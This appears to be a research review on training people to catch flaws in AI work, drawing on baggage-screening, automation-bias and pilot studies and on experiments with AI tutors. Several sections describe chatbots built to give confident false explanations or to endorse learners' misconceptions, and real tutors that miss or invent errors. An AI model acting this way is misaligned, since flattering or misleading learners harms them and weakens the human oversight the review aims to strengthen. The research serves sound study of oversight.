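People seem to learn what to expect largely from feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every image than in experiments that gave none. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which encourages people to keep saying so. In one experiment they describe, researchers falsely told people that some of their correct "no target" answers had been misses, and people became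 readier to report a target. In another, which used a mammography task, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a target. These results lend some support to the earlier worry about debriefings that dwell on missed flaws.

Telling people about the planted items does not necessarily prevent the shift. Chen and Howe's volunteers knew that the extra images were there to make targets more common, but their criterion still moved. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations about how common targets are affect searching differently when they come from experience than when they come from instructions. An organiser who tells trainees that natural flaws are rarer than planted ones should therefore check whether the reminder has any effect.

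### Whether practice carries over to new targets

Experiments on practice follow people over several sessions and then change what they have to find. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues asked 16 young adults to search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives. Each session had 300 images, 60 of them with a knife, and participants received feedback after every response. For four sessions, each participant saw only one set of four knives. In the fifth, the knives came from a set that looked different. Half of the participants started with each set, so the new knives were not harder overall than the old ones.

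The hit rate was 71% in the first session, 80% in the fourth and 76% with the unfamiliar knives. People kept five of the nine points they had gained, a transfer ratio of about 0.56. False alarms stayed at 4–5% throughout, so people had not simply become more suspicious. The researchers' own measure of sensitivity went from 0.94 to 0.97 and then to 0.96, a ratio of about two thirds. Everyone practised, so some of what carried over may be familiarity with X-ray images and the task.

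An eye tracker recorded where people looked. When they looked directly at a knife, they recognised it 77% of the time in the first session, 89% in the fourth and 85% in the fifth, which used new knives. But they did not become more likely to look at a knife. The chance was 69% in the first session, 66% in the fourth and 69% in the fifth. Practice made people faster but not more thorough. The time they took to clear a harmless bag fell from 3.9 seconds to 2.1, and by the fourth session, they had never looked directly at most of the knives they missed.

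McCarley and colleagues write in their paper that the recognition skills were largely general, but in a University of Illinois news release Kramer said that the training was mostly fairly specific to the practised items. The numbers fit the paper's description better, but the test was easy because all the targets were knives and the researchers told people beforehand that the new ones would look different. This is like practising on some wrong baselines and then meeting others, so it tells us little about transfer to a new family of flaws. McCarley and colleagues warn that unfamiliar targets could hurt performance more in real screening, and they recommend training on targets that are as varied as possible.

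In experiments by J. David Smith and his colleagues, detection dropped sharply once unfamiliar objects replaced the recurring ones, which suggests that people may not even learn a whole category. Smith told the University at Buffalo that he mainly wanted to test in the laboratory a similar drop seen among British screeners. The British observation is weak evidence on its own, since the new images may have been harder, but the laboratory experiments produced the same pattern with both abstract shapes and weapons.

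This matters as much for measurement as for training. Threat image projection inserts images of weapons from a library into the X-rays of real bags. If the library is small, screeners' scores will overstate how well they would find a real weapon. Smith's team suggested designing tests so that targets almost never repeat, and the US Transportation Security Administration responded by enlarging its libraries.

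Training at two European airports had a better result. Screeners there practised for about 20 minutes a week with a program that drew on hundreds of threat objects, showed them from up to 72 angles, combined them with thousands of bags, and adjusted the difficulty to each person. Ninety-seven screeners used this adaptive program at the first airport and 84 at the second, while others at each airport used conventional programs with much smaller libraries. Half of the threats in the test came from the adaptive program's library and half did not. After three months, screeners who used the adaptive program had improved by 1.19 standard deviations on the practised threats and 0.92 on the new ones at the first airport, and by 1.77 and 1.24 at the second. The ratio of improvement on new threats to improvement on practised ones, a rough measure of transfer, was 0.77 at the first airport and 0.70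 at the second. Screeners who used the conventional programs did not improve at the first airport and improved only a little at the second.

Each new threat in the test had a similarly shaped partner in the library, so the results don't show that a large and varied library solves the problem. Screeners may have recognised the new item because it resembled a particular one they had seen, which could also explain Smith's results. Training was less effective for knives. At the first airport, three months of it brought no clear improvement on either practised or new knives. The test also ran inside the adaptive program's own interface, which gave that program's users an advantage on every item. That advantage can't fully explain the results, because it should have helped with knives too.

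The airport results and Smith's therefore conflict less than they seem to. People do well on new targets that look like old ones, and a larger library makes it more likely that a new target will look like something in it. In a small experiment by Gonzalez and Madhavan, students who had practised on five categories of object did well on new categories. This is still the best evidence here that varied practice can also help people find targets unlike those they practised on.

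Another approach is to train people on harmless objects. In the first experiment of *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, 60 people sorted X-ray images of single objects into categories. One group saw only threats, one saw only safe objects, and one saw an equal mix of both. Everyone then judged 168 bags, half of which contained a threat that nobody had seen in training.

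| Training | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Safe objects only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Half of each | 70% | 19% | 1.45 | 0.19 |

People who had trained only on threats flagged more than a third of the harmless bags, even though the researchers had told them to treat anything they did not recognise as safe. People who had trained only on safe objects were the most reluctant to flag, despite instructions to treat unfamiliar items as dangerous. Training apparently influenced people's decisions more than the instructions did.

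The advantage of training only on safe objects may be smaller than the d' column suggests. Experiments with airport security officers suggest that the assumption of equally wide bell curves behind d' is wrong for baggage, because their d' fell when they followed an instruction to object more readily, although nothing had changed in what they could see. A measure that allows for unequal variation stayed constant:

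d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with a threat, and a value of 0.6 fitted the officers' results. With that value, the average rates in the table give a d_a of about 1.00 for training on threats only, 1.12 for training on safe objects only and 1.27 for training on half of each. On this measure, mixed training is clearly best, and training on safe objects only has just a small advantage over training on threats only. This supports having trainees study sound AI work alongside flawed work, but gives weaker support for leaving the flaws out.

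The training also had limits. In a later experiment by the same researchers, people found 67% of threats in ordinary bags but only about 41% when the objects overlapped more, and paying them for accuracy made no detectable difference. In the final experiment, people who received an improved version of the training found 81% of threats in ordinary bags, compared with 74% for people who had only practised the search task. The two groups had almost the same rate of false alarms. This comparison is more useful than the first experiment, which had no untrained group and so could not show whether training on threats helped or harmed.

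### From images to arguments

The effect of frequency appears in so many tasks that it probably carries over to written work in some form, but it may not always push people in the same direction. Caruso and colleagues contrast visual search with experiments by Levari and colleagues, in which people sorted items into categories one at a time, without feedback. When one category became rarer, people widened it. They began to see a threat in faces they would earlier have judged harmless, and to object to research proposals they would earlier have accepted.

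An overseer's job is much more like judging research proposals than looking for knives. A trainee who moves from an exercise with many flaws to a job with few may become reluctant to object, as searchers do, if colleagues regularly confirm that the work was sound. Without that feedback, the trainee may instead start objecting to trivial faults. A trial could test this by giving only half of the trainees such feedback on the job.

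Trainees also get much less practice than the searchers in McCarley's experiment, who each judged 300 bags in a session and could learn from experience that a fifth of them had a knife. A trainee who reads ten summaries, two of them flawed, can learn very little about how common flaws are. The organiser's description of the exercise might therefore influence trainees more than instructions influenced the searchers.

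Recognition skills are a less secure basis for comparison. The image contains everything a searcher needs to identify a knife, but the evidence that an AI write-up is flawed is often somewhere else, such as in the raw data or in a training run that the write-up leaves out. To find it, the overseer has to think of a check and carry it out. The searchers couldn't do this. The closest they came was deciding where to look, which did not improve with practice in McCarley's experiment.

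The searchers in these experiments had to decide without a machine marking bags as safe. An overseer who doesn't know where to look can ask the AI tutor, and may then accept its answer instead of checking.

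## Simulator experiments with failing automation

Psychologists in Berlin have studied whether people check a machine's answer or simply accept it. Volunteers ran a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that sometimes failed. For some of them, the aid had already failed during training, as an AI tutor would in a planted-flaw exercise. The computer logged what each person looked at, so the researchers could tell whether earlier failures made people check more, and whether they checked only for the kind of failure they had already seen.

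### The life-support simulation

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a spacecraft cabin in which five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other quantities within set limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. The aid then raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis with a list of steps to take. The operator orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis is right. The operator's two smaller jobs are to log a reading every minute and to click an icon whenever it appears.

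The aid can fail in two ways. It can miss a fault, and an operator who isn't watching the cabin will then make an omission error. It can also raise an alarm but identify the wrong fault, and an operator who orders the suggested repair makes a commission error.

Operators can catch both failures by looking at tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past four minutes. These readings are hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each stays visible for ten seconds. The clicks give the researchers two measures. One is how many readings a person opens per minute in the two minutes before a fault, while the aid indicates that all is well. The other applies once the aid has displayed a diagnosis. The researchers worked out in advance which readings bear on each diagnosis, and calculated

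verification score = relevant readings opened / all relevant readings

A person who opens three of the four relevant readings before ordering the repair scores 0.75. This score helps separate scrutiny from suspicion, because someone who is merely suspicious could reject a diagnosis without opening any readings and would score zero.

### Training with false diagnoses or missed faults

In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper exposed some operators to false diagnoses from an automated aid during training and only told others that the aid might fail. The operators who had met false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. However, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, recounts that these operators opened no more readings than the others while the aid was silent. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so they tested it in a mirror-image experiment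 published in 2008.

The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. Everyone first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. Before a second session, they were explicitly warned that an automated aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then practised with the aid on ten faults. For about half of the students, it missed two faults and diagnosed the other eight correctly. These students had to record every fault, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit, so they knew about the misses. For the rest, the aid diagnosed all ten faults correctly.

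A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Trained with missed faults | Only warned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
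| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The figures in the last two rows are averages for everyone, because the groups did not differ noticeably.

Training with missed faults made people watch the cabin more closely while the aid was silent, and most of them caught the first fault it missed in the test. The warned group had caught up by the second missed fault. This is a first-failure effect, in which people are much worse at catching a machine's first failure than later ones. The warned group apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in training.

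The warned group probably learned so quickly because the simulation made their mistake obvious. An omission counted as an error only once a quantity had gone far outside its limits, and by then an operator had good reason to notice. An overseer who passes a flawed write-up may never learn of the flaw. Without feedback, the advantage of training could last well beyond the first failure, though the experiment can't show this.

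By the time of the false diagnosis at the end, the warned group had also experienced two missed faults, so the equal error rates don't compare people who had seen the aid fail with people who had not. The verification scores give a cleaner comparison because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test. Training with missed faults made no noticeable difference to those scores either. About 17 of 23 people (74%) followed the false diagnosis shortly after the aid had failed twice, which suggests that the missed faults had not made them doubt its diagnoses.

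People who followed the false diagnosis were no more likely than others to have overlooked a fault that the automation missed. But they had checked the earlier, correct diagnoses less thoroughly. On the first nine faults, they opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% among people who caught the false diagnosis. An organiser who logs which readings overseers open could therefore identify those at risk of following a false diagnosis before one occurs.

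### How far vigilance spreads

Together, the two experiments are close to a direct test of whether vigilance extends beyond the kind of failure used in training. One trained people on false diagnoses and the other on missed faults, and both measured how people guarded against each. In the second, people watched a quiet system more closely after training with missed faults. This rules out an explanation that the first experiment alone would leave open, that such watching is simply harder to improve than checking a diagnosis. Rotating flaw families between trainees follows the same reasoning, but here the rotation is across two experiments.

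Bahner and colleagues see the result as partly good news because the operators distinguished a function that had failed from one that had always worked, as sensible trust requires. In the missed-fault training, all eight displayed diagnoses were correct, so trainees had some reason to rely on them. But an overseer can't wait for each kind of failure to occur before guarding against it. Earlier research by Muir and Moray had suggested instead that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another.

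The small groups limit what one can conclude. The percentages for the first missed fault come from 2 of 11 people and 8 of 10. The gap of 62 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 points. The evidence for an increase in watching is weaker, since the increase only just reached statistical significance. The evidence is weakest for the absence of an effect on following the false diagnosis. With 11 or 12 people in each group, the nearly equal rates are compatible with a true difference of about 30 points in either direction, so vigilance might spread a little without these experiments detecting it.

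The two failures also call for different behaviour. An operator checks a diagnosis in response to an alarm, but has to look for a missed fault unprompted. Practice on a misdiagnosed valve might help someone with a misdiagnosed sensor, but that would be a less demanding kind of transfer. The pair is therefore most relevant to whether practice with a tutor's false explanations also helps people catch flaws the tutor doesn't mention.

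In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system with an aid that was fully reliable, prone to misdiagnosing faults or prone to missing them. A week later, everyone encountered both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to automation bias when it misdiagnosed one. Misdiagnoses generally led to many more errors than misses did. These findings agree with the Berlin results and suggest that the vulnerability lasts for at least a week.

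Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the machine performs. For planted-flaw exercises, this supports having the AI tutor defend some flaws and say nothing about others. But the Berlin aid had only two relevant functions, and a language model has many more. It can summarise data, choose a comparison, cite sources and judge whether a result is important, and it can get any of these wrong. An organiser can plant failures only of the functions they think of, and the Berlin results give little reason to expect that trainees will extend their caution to the rest.

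### What a single early failure does

The Berlin group next studied how experience with the aid changes people. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two experiments with a revised version of the simulation. In the first, 42 engineering students worked with an aid that correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got one wrong. Another 14 students worked without an aid.

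Eighteen of the 42 students followed the false diagnosis, although all had passed a test on identifying faults and had been told to check the aid. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the students were able to solve the problem and the aid misled many of them. It made little difference whether the aid only gave a diagnosis, also recommended actions, or carried those actions out itself. The aid was still useful overall, since people who had it diagnosed nearly all of the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for people working alone.

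The second experiment tested whether one early failure would protect people against a later one. The aid gave half of the 88 students a false diagnosis at the start of the session. For every student, it then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving a false diagnosis at the end.

| Followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
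| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

An early failure cut the error rate from about 20% to 5%. Everyone had received a warning, so experiencing a failure helped beyond the warning itself. But there were only 11 errors in total, so the result depends on very few people. An exact test gives a probability of about 5% that chance alone would produce a gap this large. *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, had already reported the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent results.

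According to the click logs, among people who worked for the full two hours, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. This gap did not shrink over the session, and the extra checking did not noticeably slow people down. In the table, the early failure made a difference of six people after 5 correct diagnoses and only one after 20, but these numbers are too small to show that the benefit faded.

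People's stated trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while their checking stayed at nearly the same level. An organiser who measured only trust, using a questionnaire, would wrongly conclude that the lesson had worn off. In the experiment with a week's delay, differences in trust between the training groups also disappeared during the test. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to compress into a few hours what normally develops over months or years.

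Manzey and colleagues also did not report how often people rejected correct diagnoses, which is the false-alarm rate in this task, so d' cannot be calculated. People who had seen a failure checked more fully, which suggests that they became more careful, but they may also have become more willing to object.

In the first of the two experiments, 11 of the 18 people who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to refute it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas people who caught the error slowed down.

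To find out why, the researchers stopped the second experiment as soon as people had decided whether to follow the aid's final diagnosis, which was false, and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed it, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. Another 4 had opened them but could not correctly report what they showed, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Among the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 had trouble recalling what they had checked.

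Written reasons are valuable in a planted-flaw exercise because a log could show that a trainee opened the table behind a wrong baseline, but not that they took in the number. Having trainees copy the baseline from the data before they see the tutor's verdict would make it harder to look at the number without taking it in. The Berlin experiments did not test such a rule.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

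*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, seems to contradict these results. It concludes that automation bias occurs in both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But Manzey also helped run the Berlin experiments, in which training reduced this bias.

The two claims are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated". Even after training with missed faults, 2 of 11 people overlooked the first fault that the aid missed in the test. Two of the 44 people who had seen an early false diagnosis followed another one. Training with missed faults did not noticeably improve how people handled false diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues cite the review when they suggest giving operators practical experience with failures, so they evidently did not take it to mean that such training is useless.

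The review's claim about instructions fits the experiments more easily. All the comparison groups received explicit warnings, yet 8 of 10 people in one group still overlooked the first fault the automation missed. But because every group was warned, the experiments can't show whether warnings help a little or not at all.

The review also suggests why training has limits: complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of a machine, arises when several tasks compete for people's attention. Experience with failures may persuade people to give the machine more of their attention, but it doesn't increase the total they have. The Berlin operators had to manage the cabin and do two side tasks. An overseer who checks carefully in an exercise with plenty of time may stop doing so when thirty write-ups are waiting. A trial of planted flaws should therefore include a final test at the normal workload.

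### Pilots and unexpected emergencies

Pilots already train with staged failures, and their simulator sessions provide some evidence on how to vary such training. The NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched those they had practised. When the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

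The pilots evidently knew the procedures, since they had just carried them out. Geven attributes the result to standard drills, which give pilots no practice in recognising the different forms an emergency can take. Casner says that in these drills "people know exactly what's coming and when". Surprise itself may also have disrupted the pilots, or the unfamiliar versions may have been harder. All the pilots had trained in the usual way, so the experiment could not show whether different training would have helped.

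Researchers at Delft University of Technology compared predictable and unpredictable failure training with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Each pilot made 14 practice runs in about half an hour. Six runs involved an engine failure during take-off, four an engine failure while flying low over the runway, and four a rudder failure. Ten pilots practised each failure in a block, mostly under identical conditions, and knew in advance what would happen. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the order and varied conditions such as the timing of the failure, the side it affected and the wind. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and received an explanation after their first attempt.

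In the main test, the right engine began to lose power while the aircraft was still speeding up on the runway, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each problem separately but never with both together, and had to work out how to land. Below a critical speed, strong thrust from one engine turns the aircraft more forcefully than the pilot can correct, so they had to land fast or with little power. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. As they slowed to the critical speed, the predictable group used 56% of full throttle on average and the varied group used 19%, so the varied group seems to have understood the problem better.

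The gap of 70 percentage points is large enough to be convincing even with 20 pilots, though its 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 87 points. The assignment was not completely random. To balance the groups, the researchers moved two instructors and a pilot experienced with this class of aircraft into the predictable group, which should if anything have helped that group. Three pilots in the varied group had briefly lost control during practice, which may have taught them something the others missed, but the difference between the groups remained significant without them. The test came soon after practice, so it does not show how long the benefit would last.

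Before the main test, the pilots faced a different surprise, in which the airspeed indicator falsely showed a steady loss of speed. None of the practice concerned instruments. Pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem, and the others took 136. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with pilots with varied practice being anywhere from about 15 seconds slower to about 50 seconds faster.

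The researchers included this test mainly to check that the groups were otherwise comparable, but it also provides evidence about transfer. Varied practice helped pilots a great deal when a new problem depended on the same principle, and gave no clear benefit when it did not. This suggests that practising with many forms of wrong baseline could help overseers untangle a new case in which an untuned baseline and a missing training run together create a false gain. The result gives much less reason to expect that such practice would help them notice an invented citation.

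The varied group also struggled more during practice and generally took longer to identify the failures, as Gonzalez and Madhavan's students did when searching for several categories of object. Organisers can therefore expect trainees to do worse at first when the exercise becomes less predictable.

The Delft researchers changed the order, the conditions and the advance information all at once, so their experiment can't show which change mattered most. In planted-flaw exercises, shuffling the items and withholding the type of flaw costs almost nothing, while varying each flaw means paying experts to write and check many more versions of it. A trial that tested the two separately would show whether the cheaper change is enough.

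## Experiments with tutors that give false explanations

The pilots and the Berlin operators could do the task themselves before anything failed. A trainee with an AI tutor may not have that ability, because the tutor that gives the false explanation is also teaching the subject. Researchers have tested misleading tutors in statistics, research methods and programming. Learners' results depend heavily on what they already know.

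### Why beginners miss a tutor's errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they worked through practice problems. A button under every chatbot answer let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

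Learners had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting a chatbot's error, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology press release *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors solved an average of 25–30% of the practice problems, compared with 60–66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made none. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, and some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it. But a gap of more than 30 points suggests that many learners believed what the chatbot told them.

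Learners missed errors mainly because of how they decided what to check. Many checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew, and beginners know too little to notice many conflicts. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did because it sounded fluent and confident. People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, but we can't tell whether they judged better or just objected more without knowing how often they also reported correct answers as errors.

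This is a problem for any exercise that teaches trainees to check whatever seems wrong, because a false explanation from their only teacher may not seem wrong. Checking explanations at random might work better, because it doesn't depend on doubt. If trainees looked up a random fifth of the explanations in a textbook, and the textbook always showed whether each one was correct, the trainees would catch about 20% of the errors, which is more than Li's learners reported.

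Errors in real AI feedback can be just as hard to notice. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from convincing explanations that "silently" give them a wrong concept. Some of the feedback was more incomplete than wrong. For example, it treated Pearson's and Spearman's correlations as interchangeable without mentioning that Spearman's also works for ranked categories. An organiser who plants only plain contradictions of the textbook would give trainees no practice with omissions like this.

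A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), changed how the chatbot wrote. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but did not lead them to consult other sources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, with mixed effects on how much they learned. One would expect this from general suspicion, because a warning attached to every answer does not show which answers are wrong, and a learner who heeds it has to discount the good explanations too.

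### Tutors that let mistakes pass

A tutor can also mislead by agreeing with the learner. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to debug two machine-learning models, each with four errors planted in its code and data, such as a failure to shuffle the data. The novices debugged one model with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. For both chatbots, a separate language model with access to the solutions identified the novice's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot.

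With the agreeing chatbot, people corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more often on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse at the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. Beginners usually check a tutor by noticing when it contradicts what they believe, and a tutor that always agrees with them never does.

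In the exercise described earlier, the tutor gives every trainee the same false defence. Bo's method would allow a harder version, in which the tutor praises a trainee's own bad reason for approving a flawed summary. The trainee could then change their verdict.

AI tutors in real use often miss mistakes without being prompted to. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) classifies 1,170 replies that Google's Gemini gave to children working on programming tasks in a classroom. Gemini missed a child's error in 371 replies, identified one clearly in 151 and identified one vaguely in 33, so it missed about two thirds of the errors it could have caught. It also diagnosed nonexistent errors in 48 replies.

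Other tutors are much more accurate. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM and found factual errors in five. By contrast, an AI law tutor at the University of Wollongong gave incorrect or misleading feedback at least once in 40–54% of students' conversations when the questions were complex, and in 6–27% when they were simple.

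These differences affect what an exercise prepares people for. A trainee who has practised with one false explanation in five would meet only one in about 720 from a tutor as accurate as LearnLM, and might soon stop checking for them. With a tutor like the one at Wollongong, the organiser may not need to invent falsehoods, because experts could collect the tutor's real errors for the exercise.

### When contradictions help people learn

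Some researchers mislead learners because they expect the contradiction to confuse them, and expect that working out which side is right will deepen their understanding. D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, where an animated tutor and an animated fellow student discussed the merits of scientific studies with a human learner. The learner had to decide whether a study's methods were sound, which is unusually close to an overseer's task.

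*Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (Lehman, 2014) describes the four versions of the discussion. Both characters were right, both were wrong, or either one was right while the other disagreed. The learner then gave an opinion. Mempowered's summary, *Desirable difficulty for effective learning*, gives the sample sizes of the two experiments as 64 and 76. The first experiment caused little confusion, so in the second the characters agreed at first and disagreed later, and some learners then received a text that could resolve the disagreement. In both experiments, contradictions improved test results only for learners they had confused.

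Lehman and Graesser (2014), in *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, repeated the experiment with 32 students and replaced the tutor with a second student character. One discussion was about a study that compared a diet pill with no pill, when the control group should have received a placebo. Afterwards, students looked for flaws in new studies. The table shows the share who found the flaw when the new study resembled one they had discussed. The last column combines the two groups, using group sizes inferred from the percentages.

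| Opinions the students heard | Less confused students | More confused students | All students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 57% | 27% | 47% |
| Female character right, male wrong | 53% | 65% | 59% |
| Male character right, female wrong | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| Both wrong | 50% | 22% | 34% |

Lehman and Graesser conclude that contradictions help students who become confused, because 60–65% of these students found the flaw, compared with 27% of the confused students who had heard only correct opinions. But this comparison may be misleading, because a student who is confused when two characters correctly agree probably has a poor grasp of the topic, while a contradiction can confuse a good student too. Students confused by a contradiction did only three to eight points better than the less confused students who heard only correct opinions. Across all students, the four versions did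 not differ significantly.

The statistical evidence for the role of confusion is also weak. The paper reports a p-value of 0.067, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13.

The bottom row is the most relevant to planted flaws, because an AI tutor that defends a flawed AI summary also gives the trainee two sources that agree on something false. When asked during the discussions whether a study's methodology was good or problematic, students answered correctly 84% of the time when both characters were right and 41% when both were wrong. Even among students who were confused when both were wrong, only 22% later found the flaw in the new study. The researchers corrected the falsehoods only after the final test, so these results show the effect of a false consensus before a debriefing.

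Students who had heard contradictions did not misidentify flaws in that test more often than the others, so guessing probably doesn't explain their scores. But every study in the test contained a flaw, so it couldn't measure whether these students had become more likely to object to sound research.

*Who Benefits from Confusion Induction during Learning?* (Lehman, D'Mello and Graesser, 2013) reports another experiment, in which 167 students diagnosed flaws in research studies. In two of the four sessions, the tutor told students that a correct answer they had given was wrong or that a wrong answer was right. It corrected the falsehood at the end of each of those sessions.

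The researchers grouped the students by ability and by what they call cognitive drive, which covers interest, effort and persistence. After false praise for a wrong answer, 63% of the able, driven students indicated confusion, compared with 38% of driven students with lower ability. The able group later found 55% of the flaws in quite different studies, compared with 23% for the less able group. The groups did not differ significantly after honest feedback. These results fit Li's finding that learners need some knowledge to notice when a tutor is wrong, though the researchers made many comparisons between small groups.

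People can be confused without being told anything false. Lehman also recounts experiments in which people read how a device such as a cylinder lock works and then had to explain a breakdown, such as a key that turns without moving the bolt. Those who partly resolved their confusion understood the device better than those who stayed confused. In *Not all confusion is productive*, Sullins, Console and colleagues (2019) compared breakdowns with probing questions, tests during the lesson and a plain lecture, and found that breakdowns helped most.

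An organiser could also show a trainee a result that cannot be right, such as a model score 12 points higher than the training data should allow, and ask what went wrong. The trainee would practise diagnosis without the risk of being taught a falsehood, but would not practise resisting a persuasive tutor.

### Incorrect worked examples

In a gentler approach used in school mathematics, students study a wrong solution, usually knowing that it is wrong. Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl tested this with probability problems in 2007. Students who knew the subject fairly well did better on unfamiliar problems after studying a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions. Students who knew little did better with only correct solutions, though marking the errors in the incorrect ones helped them.

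In 2012, Kelley Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson found that studying incorrect examples helped even children with little prior knowledge. They had 74 fourth- and fifth-graders study examples about the size of decimal numbers. Children who compared correct examples with incorrect ones learned more and held fewer misconceptions than those who compared only correct examples. The two results are compatible if beginners struggle to find an error alone but can learn from it when someone points it out and puts the right answer beside it.

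Studying errors can be unpleasant, as the title of Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues' *More confusion and frustration, better learning* (2019) suggests. An organiser who judges exercises by how much trainees enjoy them might therefore drop one that works.

The success of class discussions of wrong answers also seems to depend on prior knowledge. Schools Week's *Is confusion in the classroom really such a bad thing* describes research in which such discussions led many students to change a wrong answer to the right one, provided around half the class had it right at the start. If fewer students start with the right answer, there may be nobody to argue for it.

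A planted-flaw course could follow the same progression. Beginners would first see a labelled false explanation next to the correct one. They would start looking for unlabelled false explanations only after passing a test on the relevant rule.

### Hidden errors in a children's workshop

The classroom study closest to a planted-flaw exercise is *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), in which 115 children and teenagers built their own chatbots in workshops. Another AI model graded the instructions each child wrote for the chatbot. If it found them unclear, unspecific or incoherent, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong. Nothing on the screen showed that this had happened, and the children could not turn it off.

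The 39 older students also filled in surveys, in which their self-rated awareness of AI errors rose by a little over half a point on a five-point scale. But there was no comparison group, and the workshops taught error detection directly, so the hidden errors may have contributed nothing. The students also only reported whether they could identify a made-up answer and were not tested on it.

Other results suggest that greater awareness did not always change students' behavior. Many who had learned that confident AI can be wrong still set their chatbots to sound confident. Some middle-school students built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose, and one called such a chatbot "pretty trustworthy" because it did what it was meant to do.

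The design may also have taught a misleading lesson. The false replies stopped once a child's instructions were good enough, so a child could conclude that clear instructions prevent errors. One student told the chatbot to double-check its information and reported that this "helped a lot". It may have helped, but the system would also have switched off the planted errors in response to clearer instructions. Planted flaws should therefore not depend on anything that trainees could mistake for the cause of natural flaws.

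### Whether a falsehood survives its correction

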